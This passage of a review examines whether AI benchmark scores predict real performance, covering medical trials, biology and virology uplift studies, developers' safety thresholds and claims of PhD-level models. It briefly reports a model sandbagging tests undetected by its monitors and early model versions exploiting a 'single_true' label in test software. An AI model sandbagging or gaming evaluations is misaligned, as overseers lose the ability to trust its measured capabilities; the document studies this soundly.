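- If she could always tell which of them was right, she would reach 97.5% and beat the model.

A 90% exam score measures only the model's own performance. The result in practice also depends on how well the doctor judges the model's advice, and doctors often judge it poorly. In *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance* (2026), 46 doctors who treat skin conditions each answered 16 questions with the help of a model. They did not know in advance that it was sometimes wrong. They became more accurate overall but also relied on the model when they should not have. Sánchez (2026), in *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of research on AI and diagnosis, reports that even doctors trained in the limits of AI followed its mistakes.

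Other trials found clear benefits on written cases. In *Large language models enhance diagnostic reasoning of medical students in rheumatology*, students with a model put the correct diagnosis first in 77.5% of their answers, compared with 32.4% for students without one. No student without a model correctly diagnosed one rare disease of the blood vessels. The students had much more to gain than Goh's doctors, and perhaps less reason to overrule the model.

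Specialist advice from a model can also help experienced doctors. *A large language model for complex cardiology care* (O'Sullivan, Palepu and colleagues, 2026) tested AMIE, Google's experimental medical system, with nine general cardiologists, using a version based on Gemini 2.0 Flash. For each of 107 past patients with a suspected inherited heart disease, one cardiologist wrote an assessment with AMIE and another wrote one without it. Specialists who did not know which assessments were assisted found clinically significant errors in 13.1% of the assisted ones and 24.3% of the unassisted ones. They preferred the assisted assessment in 46.7% of cases and the unassisted one in 32.7%.

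The specialists saw no clear difference in the diagnoses. AMIE helped mainly with plans for treatment and further tests, where the unassisted cardiologists tended to leave things out. It also sometimes invented findings, including an abnormality of the heart muscle that it withdrew when a cardiologist questioned the finding. Because the trial used old records, it could not show whether AMIE's help would have made any patient healthier.

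### Trials in working clinics

The best evidence on patients' health comes from a trial in Kenya, in which 9,691 patients took part between April and July 2025. In *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care*, Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues (2026) randomised 103 clinical officers, who treat patients after a three-year diploma, to work with or without a tool based on a May 2025 version of GPT-4o. The tool read their notes during each consultation and showed a green, yellow or red signal with advice.

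Treatment failed within 14 days for 2.2% of patients whose clinician had the tool and 2.0% of the others. Failure included returning with unresolved symptoms, needing emergency care, or being harmed by a missed diagnosis or wrong prescription. After adjustment for differences between clinics and clinicians, the odds of failure were 23% lower with the tool, with a margin of error from 45% lower to 8% higher. The raw rate was higher with the tool and the adjusted odds were lower, probably because the two groups were spread unevenly across clinics. One clinic had 1,088 patients in the group with the tool and 401 in the other.

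This null result is weak evidence about GPT-4o's medical knowledge. Only 20 in every 1,000 control patients had a treatment failure, so even perfect advice could have prevented at most 20 failures per 1,000 patients. The trial was large enough to detect a 50% reduction in failures, but not a 20% reduction. Deaths and hospital stays were even rarer, and a trial would have needed more than 100,000 patients to detect a modest change in them. *A primer on evaluation methods for large language models in healthcare* (2026) notes that the outcomes that matter most, such as deaths, are also the hardest to attribute to a model.

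Clinicians also left much of the advice unused. A panel of Kenyan doctors reviewed 1,000 pieces of advice that came with a red signal and judged 92% of them safe and appropriate, or mostly so. Clinicians followed 20% in full and 57% in part. The panel thought the clinicians' decision to follow or ignore the advice was justified in 28% of cases.

Experts rated clinicians' notes and treatment plans higher when the clinicians had the tool. The higher ratings may partly reflect better writing rather than better care, because clinicians could copy the tool's suggestions into their notes. *Reasoning in Real World Clinical Care* (2026) describes a study in 16 Kenyan clinics where harmful AI recommendations appeared in 7.8% of consultations. Clinicians fully or partly adopted 59% of these recommendations, but no patient was harmed as a result.

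In China, a chatbot improved consultations without a detectable effect on medical decisions. Tao, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions*, randomised 2,069 hospital patients to talk to the chatbot before seeing a specialist or to see the specialist directly. The chatbot, which used a small OpenAI model, took a history and wrote a report for the specialist. Consultations lasted 3.1 minutes with the chatbot and 4.4 without it, and patients who used it found it easier to communicate with the doctor. Those patients also spent 3.5 minutes with the chatbot, so only the doctors saved time. Specialists in the control group received only the patient's age and sex, so a paper questionnaire might have produced some of the same benefit.

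AMIE has also interviewed real patients, in a Boston clinic between April and November 2025. *A prospective clinical feasibility study of a conversational diagnostic AI* (Brodeur, Koshy and colleagues, 2026) reports that its list of possible diagnoses included the final one for 90% of 100 patients. This version used Gemini 2.5 Pro and asked questions until it had enough information, which may be why it avoided much of the first loss in Bean's trial. The patients also did not have to choose from the list, because a doctor saw them within five days.

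The study had no control group, so it can't show that the interviews improved care. Doctors read AMIE's conversation before the appointment, which could have influenced the final diagnosis. Reviewers rated AMIE's diagnoses about as highly as the doctors', but found the doctors' treatment plans more practical and cost-effective. The clinic also left out emergencies, pregnant patients and mental health problems.

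### The same model with different instructions

In *A prospective randomized study of patient-centered AI for clinical visit preparation* (Tan, Thompson and colleagues, 2026), 802 American adults used Gemini 2.5 Flash to prepare for a medical appointment between November 2025 and May 2026. Some used it as a plain chatbot, while others used the same model with instructions that told it to gather background, explain what to expect and draw up questions for the doctor.

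Among survey respondents, 74% of those who used the chatbot with the detailed instructions felt prepared, compared with 57% of those who used the plain chatbot. Clinicians judged the preparation comprehensive in 67% of the conversations they reviewed from the first group and 51% from the second. Both groups used Gemini 2.5 Flash, so a difference in medical knowledge cannot explain these gaps, and the model's score on a question set could not have predicted them. The trial had no group without AI, so it does not show how much either version helped. Patients' and clinicians' ratings were not significantly correlated, and feeling prepared may not lead to a better appointment.

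### Which steps the trials test

These trials mostly test whether using the model is a good idea, the last of the four steps from answers to a decision, and none tests scoring.

| Trial | Model | Comparison group | Main outcome | Step tested |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bean and colleagues | GPT-4o, Llama 3, Command R+ | People using their usual sources | Conditions named, action chosen | Generalisation (models alone); extrapolation and use (with people) |
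| Goh and colleagues | GPT-4 | Doctors without it | Marks for diagnostic reasoning | Generalisation (model alone); use (with doctors) |
| O’Sullivan and colleagues | Gemini 2.0 Flash | Cardiologists without it | Specialists' ratings | Use |
| Agweyu and colleagues | GPT-4o | Clinicians without it | Treatment failure in 14 days | Use |
| Tao and colleagues | GPT-4.0 mini | Patients without it | Consultation time, communication | Use |
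| Brodeur and colleagues | Gemini 2.5 Pro | None | Safety and quality of the interview | Extrapolation |
| Tan and colleagues | Gemini 2.5 Flash | Same model, minimal instructions | Patients' sense of preparation | Use |

All these models are older than the ones that now lead on Humanity's Last Exam (HLE). Nobody appears to have repeated Bean's trial with a current model and published the results, but the original figures suggest what would have to improve. Users named a relevant condition about half as often as the models mentioned one. If a model's knowledge had been perfect and nothing else had changed, users' success would have risen only from about 34.5% to 36% (34.5 / 0.949).

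A model that asked better questions and drew out every important symptom might mention a relevant condition in 95% of conversations instead of 69%. If users still passed on only half of these suggestions, they would succeed about 48% of the time, barely more often than the control group did without a model. For users to do clearly better, the model would also have to help them recognise which of its suggestions was right.

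## Whether biology and virology scores show help towards weapons

AI developers also use expert question sets to judge whether a model could help someone make a biological weapon. A company that misjudges what a high score means may withhold a useful model from medical researchers or release a dangerous one. As in medicine, the most direct evidence comes from trials that measure uplift, or how much better people do a task with an AI system than with the help they would otherwise have.

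### Three sets of biology questions

In a review for Epoch AI, *Do the biorisk evaluations of AI labs actually measure the risk*, Ho and Berg (2025) examined the biological tests of eight AI companies. The most common tests were three public question sets.

The Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy (WMDP) has 1,273 multiple-choice questions on biology and 408 on chemistry. It is meant to help researchers remove hazardous knowledge from models, so it tests knowledge rather than laboratory skill. Ho and Berg think many of the questions resemble those in a science quiz.

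LAB-Bench, from FutureHouse, covers the work of a research assistant, such as interpreting figures and working with DNA sequences. For the ProtocolQA section, FutureHouse inserted errors into published protocols (written instructions for experiments). The model is given a description of what went wrong and has to provide a fix for the procedure. Ho and Berg doubt that these artificial errors resemble real ones, and point out that anyone following a published protocol could look up the correct version.

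The Virology Capabilities Test (VCT) comes closest to laboratory practice. SecureBio, a non-profit that works on preventing pandemics, describes the test in *AIs can provide expert-level virology assistance*. It asked virologists for problems from their own experiments and received over 500 questions from 68 people with an average of almost six years' research experience. Other experts reviewed and edited them without knowing who had written them. SecureBio then dropped the questions that non-experts could answer with a web search, leaving 322, of which 221 include an image.

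A typical VCT question describes an experiment and asks what went wrong or what to do next. It is meant to test tacit knowledge, which scientists learn more from practice and colleagues than from publications. The official answer is the consensus of a few virologists. SecureBio left out general laboratory methods and some material it considered too hazardous.

### What the virology scores mean

The first four scores below come from SecureBio. The others come from OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) and Anthropic's system card for Claude Mythos 5.1 (September 2026). A system card is a document in which a developer describes a new model's tests and safeguards.

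| Who or what answered | VCT score |
|---|---|
| Virologists, in their own specialities | 22.1% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet (2024) | 33.6% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro (2025) | 37.6% |
| o3 (2025) | 43.8% |
| GPT-6 Astra (2026) | 55.8% |
| Claude Mythos 5.1 (2026) | 58% |

o3 did better than 94% of virologists on questions matched to each virologist's speciality. The virologists scored only 22% in the areas they had named as their strongest, partly because the marking is strict. Each question lists four to ten statements, and an answer earns a mark only if it selects every true statement and no false one.

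Suppose a question has six statements, and a person has an independent 78% chance of judging each one correctly. The chance of getting all six right is 0.78⁶, or about 22%. With an 87% chance per statement, it rises to about 43%. The gap between the virologists' and o3's scores may therefore come from a difference of only nine percentage points in accuracy on each statement.

Another explanation, from SecureBio, is that individual virologists were poor at guessing the consensus, while models had learned it from papers, forums and patents by many specialists. A virologist who gives a different answer may be describing what works in her own laboratory. The answer key may also contain mistakes, as in Humanity's Last Exam (HLE), and SecureBio noticed a few questions on which models' answers consistently differed from it.

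VCT no longer separates the leading models well. With 322 questions, a score of 58% has a margin of error of about 5 points. When Anthropic updated its version of the test, Claude Opus 5's score fell from 59% to 55% and Claude Mythos 5's rose from 56% to 59%, which reversed their order.

### From a right answer to a weapon

SecureBio stresses that VCT does not measure how hazardous a model is, because virologists use the same methods every day in beneficial research. A person who wanted to cause harm would also need manual skill, a laboratory, materials, a workable plan and the persistence to continue after many failures. No test of a model can measure a person's intention to do harm.

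Ho and Berg discuss two of these gaps. Written questions cannot test physical tacit knowledge, such as a feel for handling equipment. Virology also requires laboratories that are expensive and hard to set up without attracting attention. But they think sceptics may exaggerate both, because virologists do not seem to rank physical skill well above the other obstacles, and many people already have access to a laboratory.

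Another gap, also seen in the medical trials, is that an expert has already put the problem into technical terms, and a beginner might not be able to do that. SecureBio partly accepts this, but replies that manuals, tutorials and the models themselves can help a beginner reach the problems that VCT covers.

People can agree about a score and still disagree about the danger. Suppose a project has five stages and a beginner has a 20% chance of completing each. The chance of completing all five is 0.2⁵, or about 1 in 3,100. If a model raises the chance at one stage to 80%, the overall chance becomes about 1 in 780. The beginner will still almost certainly fail, but the chance of success has quadrupled, which could matter if many people tried.

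### Trials of planning on paper

The earliest uplift trials asked people to write plans. In 2024 Mouton, Lucas and Guest at RAND, a research institute, compared teams that planned an imaginary attack using only the internet with teams that also had a language model. Teams using one model did slightly worse than the internet-only teams and teams using another did slightly better, but these differences could have been due to chance. The models often refused to help, so the study partly measured their safeguards.

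In the same year, OpenAI tested GPT-4 with 50 biologists who had doctorates and 50 students, using a research version that refused fewer requests. On a ten-point scale for accuracy, the model raised the biologists' average by 0.88 points and the students' by 0.25. Neither gain was statistically significant.

In Anthropic's 2025 planning trials with Claude 3.7 Sonnet and the Claude 4 models, people with the models did better than people with only the internet, but in the earlier trial even the best plan contained mistakes that would have made it fail. Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, criticise such trials for having only about eight to ten participants.

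The scoring of the Claude Opus 4 trial is also hard to interpret. Ho and Berg report that the control group, which used the internet, scored 25% and that Anthropic set the level for "significant additional risk" at five times the control group's score, or 125%. If 100% was the highest possible score, nobody could have reached that level. Anthropic did not publish the rubric or the range of possible scores.

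In a 2026 trial, people who planned a virology task with Claude Mythos Preview made an average of 4.3 critical errors, compared with 6.6 for those who used the older Claude Opus 4.6. A plan with four critical errors would presumably still fail.

### A trial with 153 novices in a laboratory

The research organisation Active Site ran the largest trial of physical laboratory work, reported in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026). Between June and August 2025, 153 people with little or no laboratory experience, most of them undergraduates, worked in a real laboratory. They had 39 four-hour sessions for five tasks, including measuring small volumes of liquid, growing cells, assembling DNA and producing a harmless virus.

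A randomly chosen half of the participants could use the internet and models from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI that had their usual safety filters switched off. The other half could use the internet but no AI. Participants received only safety training, four hours of instruction in using language models, and a statement of each goal. They had to work out the methods and choose the materials themselves. The staff who judged the results did not know which group had produced them.

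The main outcome was completing the three central tasks. Four of the 77 people with models did so (5.2%), as did five of the 76 without (6.6%). The ratio of these rates is 0.79, with a 95% interval from 0.24 to 2.62, so models might have cut the success rate to about a quarter or multiplied it by about 2.6.

The trial therefore can't rule out the benefit that experts predicted. Specialists and experienced forecasters expected 12% of the internet group and 27% of the model group to succeed, a ratio of 2.25, which is within the interval. Hong and colleagues planned for even higher rates. With so few successes, the trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds.

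Other results suggest that the models helped a little. In the cell-growing task, 68.8% of people with models succeeded, compared with 55.3% of those without, and they finished about six days earlier on average. The difference in success rates narrowly missed statistical significance, but it was significant among people who attended at least 35 sessions. Hong and colleagues divided the procedures into 22 steps, and the model group had the higher completion rate at 21 of them.

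Hong and colleagues also pooled the tasks in an analysis they had not planned. They estimated that models make success at a typical task of this kind 1.42 times as likely, with an interval from 0.74 to 2.62. That would be a modest benefit, but there may be no benefit.

Participants found that models could explain how to grow cells but often gave wrong DNA sequences and materials for the assembly task. People with models requested supplies sooner than the others but chose the right ones about as often. Both groups rated YouTube as the most helpful resource, perhaps because a video can show what a technique looks like when done properly. As the trial went on, model users became less convinced that the models had helped them, while people without models became more convinced that models would have helped.

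The trial left out some of the obstacles to making a weapon. Active Site supplied the laboratory and materials, divided the work into separate tasks and simplified some of them. But a determined person could work for longer than the trial's eight weeks.

### Novices answering the questions with help

Zhang and colleagues tested uplift with computer-based tasks instead. They recruited 57 novices for eight sets of biology tasks, including VCT and parts of LAB-Bench and HLE. Ten of them, from fields such as English and philosophy, answered written and multiple-choice questions over two months, alternating between using models and using only the internet. The other 47, who had scientific and programming backgrounds, each typically did one longer computing task.

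On VCT, the novices scored 5.1% without models and 27.7% with them, slightly better than the virologists. This was still well short of the 43.8% that o3, one of the models available to them, had scored alone in SecureBio's test. As in the medical trials, people failed to use much of what the models could do.

Zhang and colleagues report that novices with models were "4.16× more accurate", with an interval from 2.63 to 6.87, but this number is an odds ratio. Odds are the chance of being right divided by the chance of being wrong. At 5% accuracy, the odds are 0.05/0.95, or 0.053. Multiplying by 4.16 gives odds of 0.219, or an accuracy of about 18%, so accuracy rose to about three and a half times its original level.

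The one clear exception was a long virology design task, on which people with models scored 53% and people without them scored 58%. Zhang and colleagues had given both groups the paper describing the central method, and they suspect that this removed most of the models' advantage. If so, models help largely by finding the right information. An error in the instructions and some refusals make this result less certain.

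### Why the two trials disagree

Both trials used models from the middle of 2025, including o3, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Opus 4, so the age of the models does not explain the difference. Chance probably does not explain it either, because the two studies' intervals barely overlap. Converted as before, the interval in the computer study shows models multiplying accuracy by about 2.4 to 5.3, while the interval for Active Site's pooled estimate was 0.74 to 2.62.

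The most likely explanation is that the two studies required participants to produce different things. In the computer study, someone could copy a model's answer and get the mark without understanding it. Participants in the laboratory had to use the advice to produce living cells or correctly assembled DNA, and a single wrong material could make the experiment fail even if most of the advice was good. Question scores therefore predict uplift well when the task is answering questions, so the computer study is weak evidence about physical work.

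The participants also differed. Half of Active Site's participants had backgrounds in biological subjects and may have needed less help with basic concepts. The multiple-choice results in the computer study come from only ten people, a few of whom found questions from HLE and LAB-Bench online.

Neither trial tested current models. GPT-6 Astra scores 12 points higher than o3 on VCT, and newer models may make fewer mistakes with DNA sequences, one of the main problems in the laboratory, and may be better at asking novices what they have done so far. Only a new trial can measure how much any such improvements help novices.

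Both trials also studied novices. SecureBio's *The Role of Evals in the Biorisk Evidence Hierarchy* argues that the first people to misuse AI this way will probably be those who could almost do it without AI. They would ask better questions than novices and notice more of a model's mistakes. No published trial appears to have measured uplift for experienced scientists in a physical laboratory.

### How scores enter safety decisions

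OpenAI applies its "High" safeguards if a model can meaningfully help novices create known biological or chemical threats. To assess this, it uses VCT and three other question sets, along with expert testing and earlier laboratory studies. It sets most of its thresholds at the score of an expert who does better than 80% of colleagues.

| Question set | Questions | Threshold | GPT-6 Astra | Counting refusals as correct |
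|---|---|---|---|---|
| VCT | 322 | 31% | 55.8% | 63.1% |
| ProtocolQA, with written answers | 108 | 54% | 41.4% | 45.4% |
| Tacit knowledge | 60 | 80% | 63.3% | 90.0% |
| TroubleshootingBench | 156 | 36.4% | 48.4% | 63.5% |

GPT-6 Astra exceeded the threshold on three of the four sets once OpenAI counted refusals as correct answers. On the tacit knowledge set, the scores correspond to 38 correct answers and 16 refusals out of 60 questions. Excluding the refusals would give 86% (38/44), also above the threshold, but counting them as wrong would give 63% (38/60), below it. SecureBio has found a similar problem in two of its other biology sets, where some models refuse between 35% and 90% of the questions.

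A high score on one kind of troubleshooting question does not guarantee a high score on another. GPT-6 Astra scored far above the virologists on VCT. On OpenAI's version of ProtocolQA, which required written answers explaining how to fix a published procedure, it scored below the strongest of the 19 scientists who took the test.

OpenAI says it is treating the model as "High" as a precaution, and that further laboratory trials could change this decision. It uses four other tests, rather than these question sets, to decide whether a model has reached the next level, "Critical", which covers helping experts develop new threats or completing the whole process without people. In these tests, models predict the results of unpublished experiments. GPT-6 Astra did not reach the threshold on any of the four. In the one about how changes to a human protein affect its function, it scored 0.40 against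 a threshold of 0.60.

Anthropic has two similar levels. CB-1 means a model can significantly help people with basic technical training to make known chemical or biological weapons. CB-2 means it can replace the rare specialists whom a well-funded team would need to develop new ones. Anthropic treats a VCT score as notable if it matches the virologists' average of 22.1%, which Mythos 5.1 far exceeds. But Anthropic had already treated less capable models as CB-1 as a precaution, so the exact score had little effect on the decision.

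The CB-1 safeguards include filters that check conversations as they happen, limits on who can get exemptions, rewards for reporting weaknesses and protection against theft of the model. Anthropic also restricts some biology research uses of Mythos 5.1, although it concluded that the model had not reached CB-2.

Anthropic's CB-2 tests do not include VCT. They rely on a planning exercise, two prediction and design tasks, and experts who try to develop dangerous scenarios with the model. The biology experts gave Mythos 5.1 a median rating of 2 out of 4 for how much it helped them, which means it saved an expert meaningful time. No expert has yet given any model a 4, the level of a world-leading specialist. The ratings vary a good deal. Two chemists compared the model to a knowledgeable expert, and a third gave it 0.

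In the planning exercise, five teams of biologists and AI specialists had 16 hours with the model to work out how to protect a crop from an engineered disease. Graders could not reliably tell the teams with a plant disease specialist from those without one. This suggests the model can make up for some missing expertise, but there was no comparison group without a model.

The experts also found that Mythos 5.1 gave overoptimistic plans, invented some figures, and rarely produced new ideas. People who knew enough to challenge it caught more of its errors. Anthropic cites these weaknesses in deciding against CB-2. In June it had called the same decision for Mythos 5 "a much less clear judgment" than for earlier models. MCNAIR says in its *Review of the CB Risk Determination in the Claude Mythos 5.1* that the newest automated CB-2 test it knows of dates from May 2026.

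### An early warning or poor evidence

Ho and Berg's main criticism in 2025 was that public question sets made up a large part of companies' biological testing but were hard to connect with real danger. These sets accounted for about 40% of Anthropic's tests, half of OpenAI's and 80% of Google DeepMind's. Models already scored close to the maximum on WMDP and much of LAB-Bench. The companies described most of their other tests too briefly for outsiders to judge, and Ho and Berg found no biological test results from xAI, Mistral, Alibaba or DeepSeek.

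Reporting was incomplete even for the public sets. *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* (2025) checked reports against a list of details readers need to interpret a result. OpenAI's o3 report gave all or part of 11 of the 20 relevant details for ProtocolQA, and of 8 of the 22 for a set of longer questions. Peppin, Reuel and colleagues (2025), in *The Reality of AI and Biorisk*, called for more rigorous tests that target the risk more precisely.

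AI Frontiers' *AIs Are Disseminating Expert-Level Virology Skills* went beyond the evidence when, after VCT's release, it took the scores as a clear warning that public AI systems risk "turning amateurs into capable threat actors". Active Site found that novices with models of that generation mostly failed at the laboratory work, though its results do not show that the models gave no help.

*AI companies’ eval reports mostly don’t support their claims* objects that companies make the opposite mistake by reporting strong results on dangerous tasks and then calling their models safe without explaining why. If a company argues that high scores do not show danger because the questions leave out physical work, it needs separate evidence that the physical work would stop people.

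SecureBio defends the question sets mainly on cost. Making one costs tens or hundreds of thousands of dollars, while a large enough laboratory trial costs millions and might happen once a year, much less often than developers release models. SecureBio suggests using occasional trials to find out which question scores correlate with uplift, then tracking those scores for each new model. It has an interest in this argument because it makes such tests, but no other method could currently keep pace with new releases.

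Weak evidence can also be enough to justify precautions. If a disaster would do 10,000 times as much harm as the safeguards that would prevent it, the safeguards are worth having when the chance of disaster without them is above 1 in 10,000. A developer could therefore apply them while believing that the model is probably harmless. Ho and Berg reached a similar conclusion. They found no strong evidence that Claude Opus 4 could help amateurs make weapons, but they largely agreed with Anthropic's decision to apply stricter safeguards because nobody could rule it out.

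This argument has limits, because safeguards also block legitimate research and the chance of a disaster is very hard to estimate. It supports precautions in proportion to the danger, but a VCT score still does not prove that a model gives practical help.

### What a low score can rule out

Ho and Berg consider low scores good evidence that a model adds minimal risk, because it cannot pass on knowledge it lacks. They find high scores ambiguous, since a model may have the necessary knowledge and still be of little practical help.

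For example, suppose that there is a 30% chance that a new model could substantially help a novice. A model with that ability would beat the virologists' average on VCT 95% of the time, and one without it would do so 70% of the time. If the new model beats the average, the chance that it could help rises only to about 37%:

0.3 × 0.95 / (0.3 × 0.95 + 0.7 × 0.7) ≈ 0.37

If the model scores below the average, the chance falls to about 7%:

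0.3 × 0.05 / (0.3 × 0.05 + 0.7 × 0.3) ≈ 0.07

A low score is reassuring only if the model tried to answer and had suitable tools. A model that refuses may know the answer, and extra training or better software could raise its score. A model might also hide what it can do. When OpenAI instructed GPT-6 Astra to underperform on tests, the model could do so without its monitors detecting it.

VCT can no longer provide this reassurance for leading models, all of which score far above the virologists' average. It could still do so for small models, or for models whose developers say they have removed dangerous knowledge. For the strongest models, developers need tests that those models still fail, such as OpenAI's test in which models predict the results of unpublished experiments.

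Those tests can have faults too. OpenAI has retired one in which a model had to find which one of five proteins would bind to a target. Some early versions of GPT-6 Astra worked out from a label in the test's software, which included "single_true", that there was only one right answer. GPT-6 Astra itself scored zero on this test, while its predecessor had scored 7.6%.

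## What developers and officials claim from the scores

Companies that build AI models also use question scores to tell the public how capable their models are. In September 2024, OpenAI claimed that a model had beaten people with PhDs on one test. Within a year, technology executives described their models as experts in every subject.

### o1 and the PhD holders

OpenAI's *Learning to reason with LLMs* (2024) said that o1 "exceeds human PhD-level accuracy" on GPQA. The experts with PhDs whom OpenAI recruited to answer the GPQA Diamond questions scored just under 70%, according to a news report that Human Progress reproduces. o1 scored 77.3% on single attempts, and 78.0% when OpenAI took its most common answer from 64 attempts.

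This is fairer than the usual comparison with the 65% figure because the people and the model answered the same questions. It also confirms that new specialists do worse on Diamond than the original checkers.

OpenAI added that o1 was not necessarily "more capable than a PhD in all respects", only better at "some problems that a PhD would be expected to solve". The caveat is accurate, but even the narrower claim depends heavily on physics. o1 scored 92.8% in physics, 69.2% in biology and 64.7% in chemistry. Comparing these figures and GPT-4o's with the two models' overall scores shows that about 43% of the questions were physics, 47% chemistry and 10% biology. On chemistry and biology together, o1 was therefore right about 65% of the time:

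(0.47 × 64.7 + 0.10 × 69.2) / 0.57 ≈ 65.5

The announcement gives no expert scores by subject. If the experts were equally good in all three subjects, o1 did worse than the chemists, about as well as the biologists and far better than the physicists. But the physicists may have done better than the other two groups.

### A forecast about saturating HLE

In February 2025 OpenAI's deep research, an agent that searches the web and writes reports, scored 26.6% on Humanity's Last Exam (HLE). McKenna (2025), in *OpenAI's deep research can complete 26% of Humanity's Last Exam*, took this as a sign that AI might be over a quarter of the way to knowing more than humanity does. But somebody already knows the answer to every question in HLE, so a model with a perfect score would have matched the contributors' combined knowledge without exceeding it.

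McKenna also quotes Frank Downing, a research director at the investment firm ARK Invest, who predicted that models could saturate HLE within 12 months, "effectively surpassing expert-level technical knowledge and reasoning capability". His timing was too optimistic, as the best score on Scale AI's list was 46.4% in May 2026, 15 months later. Scores with tools have since reached 70%, so saturation may not be far off.

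Downing's conclusion is right in the sense that a model that saturated HLE would answer hard questions in more fields than any person could. But its score would not show that it could answer chemistry questions better than chemists, because HLE has no measured expert score.

McKenna reports that Dan Hendrycks, who led the development of HLE, said humans would have met their match on such questions once models scored over 50%. This claim also lacks a human score for comparison, so the 50% threshold is arbitrary.

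### Grok 4

Elon Musk's company xAI released Grok 4 in July 2025 and called it "the most intelligent model in the world". xAI's *Grok 4* (2025) describes Grok 4 Heavy, the more powerful version, as the first model to score 50% on HLE. The announcement later gives the exact figure as 50.7%, on only the questions without images. The model scored 44.4% with tools on the full exam, according to Scientific American's *New Grok 4 Takes on 'Humanity's Last Exam'*, which is why researchers have reported two different scores for it.

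At the launch of Grok 4, Musk said that "with respect to academic questions" it was "better than Ph.D. level in every subject, no exceptions" (Buntz, 2025, *xAI releases Grok 4, claiming Ph.D.-level smarts across all fields*). A month later, the BBC's *OpenAI claims GPT-5 model boosts ChatGPT to 'PhD level'* quoted him as saying that it was "better than PhD level in everything". Musk may have said both, but readers who saw only the second would not know he had limited the claim to academic questions.

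Musk also claimed near-perfect GRE results in every subject. Even for people, GRE scores are only weakly related to later research output. He then predicted that Grok 4 might discover new technologies by the end of 2025 and would "almost certainly" discover new physics within two years. A score on questions with known answers gave little support to a forecast about one particular model, although the general idea was not far-fetched, as AI has since made discoveries.

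Early reports also suggested that Grok 4 was uneven at ordinary work. Alex Olteanu, a data science editor who tested it, told Scientific American that it was strong in mathematics and programming but fell short when he asked it to analyse a 170-page PDF. Other users reported simple mistakes in its code.

### GPT-5

In August 2025, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, told reporters that GPT-3 had felt like talking to a high school student and GPT-4 like talking to a college student, the BBC reports. He said GPT-5 was the first model that felt like "a PhD-level expert". At the launch event he called it "a legitimate PhD-level expert in anything, any area you need, on demand", according to Pique Newsmagazine.

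OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-5* (2025) promised "expert-level intelligence in everyone's hands" and reported a GPQA score of 88.4%. That score came from GPT-5 pro, a version that reasons for longer and that OpenAI offered to Pro subscribers. Free users got the standard model, and a smaller one after they reached their usage limit.

The announcement included better evidence than GPQA scores. On an internal test of tasks from over 40 occupations, GPT-5's work was as good as or better than an expert's in roughly half the cases. Two equally good professionals would each score at least 50%, because a tie counts in favour of both. GPT-5 was therefore close to the experts on these tasks, or somewhat behind them.

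OpenAI was more careful where a mistake could hurt someone. It wrote that ChatGPT "does not replace a medical professional". Although a PhD-level expert in anything could presumably help a novice in biology, OpenAI also wrote that it had no definitive evidence that the model could meaningfully help a novice cause severe biological harm.

### What HLE's makers wrote in *Nature*

*A benchmark of expert-level academic questions to assess AI capabilities*, published by the makers of HLE in January 2026, makes a narrower claim. It says that high accuracy would demonstrate expert-level performance on closed questions and up-to-date scientific knowledge, but would not by itself suggest autonomous research ability or artificial general intelligence (AGI), usually understood as the ability to do most of what people can do intellectually. The paper explains that HLE tests structured academic problems,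 not "open-ended research or creative problem-solving abilities".

These limits fit the evidence from research well. Claude Fable 5 scored higher on HLE than GPT-6 Astra but solved none of the Erdős problems. Agents that could answer most graduate-level questions still wrote machine learning papers that reviewers rejected.

"Humanity's Last Exam" is less careful about low scores. Its abstract describes a "marked gap" between models and "the expert human frontier" on closed-ended academic questions, but the benchmark's developers had not measured how experts score and had removed most of the questions that models could answer.

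"Humanity's Last Exam" presents its test to policymakers as a common reference point for discussing AI's risks and the rules it may need. An official who took the early scores as the gap between AI and human experts would have thought models were much further behind than the evidence showed. An official who now takes a score of 80% on HLE-Diamond as proof of research ability would overestimate them. To decide whether a hospital may rely on a model, or whether a laboratory must restrict one, officials need evidence of how well the model does the actual work.

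### Release pages in autumn 2026

Developers now put tasks and discoveries first in their announcements. When OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra in September 2026, its announcement opened with computer use, professional work and long-standing mathematical problems that the model had helped solve. Scores on GPQA Diamond and HLE appeared only in a table at the end.

Saturation is one likely reason, since a high score on GPQA Diamond no longer sets a new model apart. On HLE with tools, Astra was almost eight points behind its competitor Claude Fable 5.1, which gave OpenAI another reason not to open with these results. The second paragraph, near the top of the page, still cites a question-set score, Astra's 98% on FrontierMath Tier 4, whose problems have fixed answers.

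Anthropic has made the same change. It reported that Claude Fable 5.1 scored 52.6% on Terminal-Bench Science, up from 24.7% for Claude Fable 5 (Buntz, 2026, *Anthropic doubles a science benchmark score with Fable 5.1*). OpenAI's table gives Claude Fable 5 21.4%, so a three-point difference on this test may come from who ran it. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2* (2026) begins with work the models did before release, including designing three working electronic devices, solving two open problems about black holes and writing a computer-checked proof of Fermat's Last Theorem in 30 hours.

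Such achievements are much better evidence of research ability than a GPQA score, because nobody could have looked up the solutions to the black hole problems. But a list of successes does not show how often the model fails, and neither does praise from customers whom the developer has chosen to quote. For example, OpenAI's page for GPT-6 Astra quotes Niko Grupen of Harvey, a legal software company, as saying that the model approaches legal work "the way a discerning lawyer does".

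The claims have also grown bolder. At a press briefing for GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, said "Welcome to the AGI era" (Franzen, 2026, *'Welcome to the AGI era'*). OpenAI's charter defines AGI as highly autonomous systems that "outperform humans at most economically valuable work". Astra scored 59.3% on Agents' Last Exam and 41.4% on AutomationBench, a test of workflows in business software. These scores were high for the time, but OpenAI's table includes no human scores, so the results cannot show that Astra outperforms people. Neither test covers physical work, which makes up much of the economically valuable work people do.

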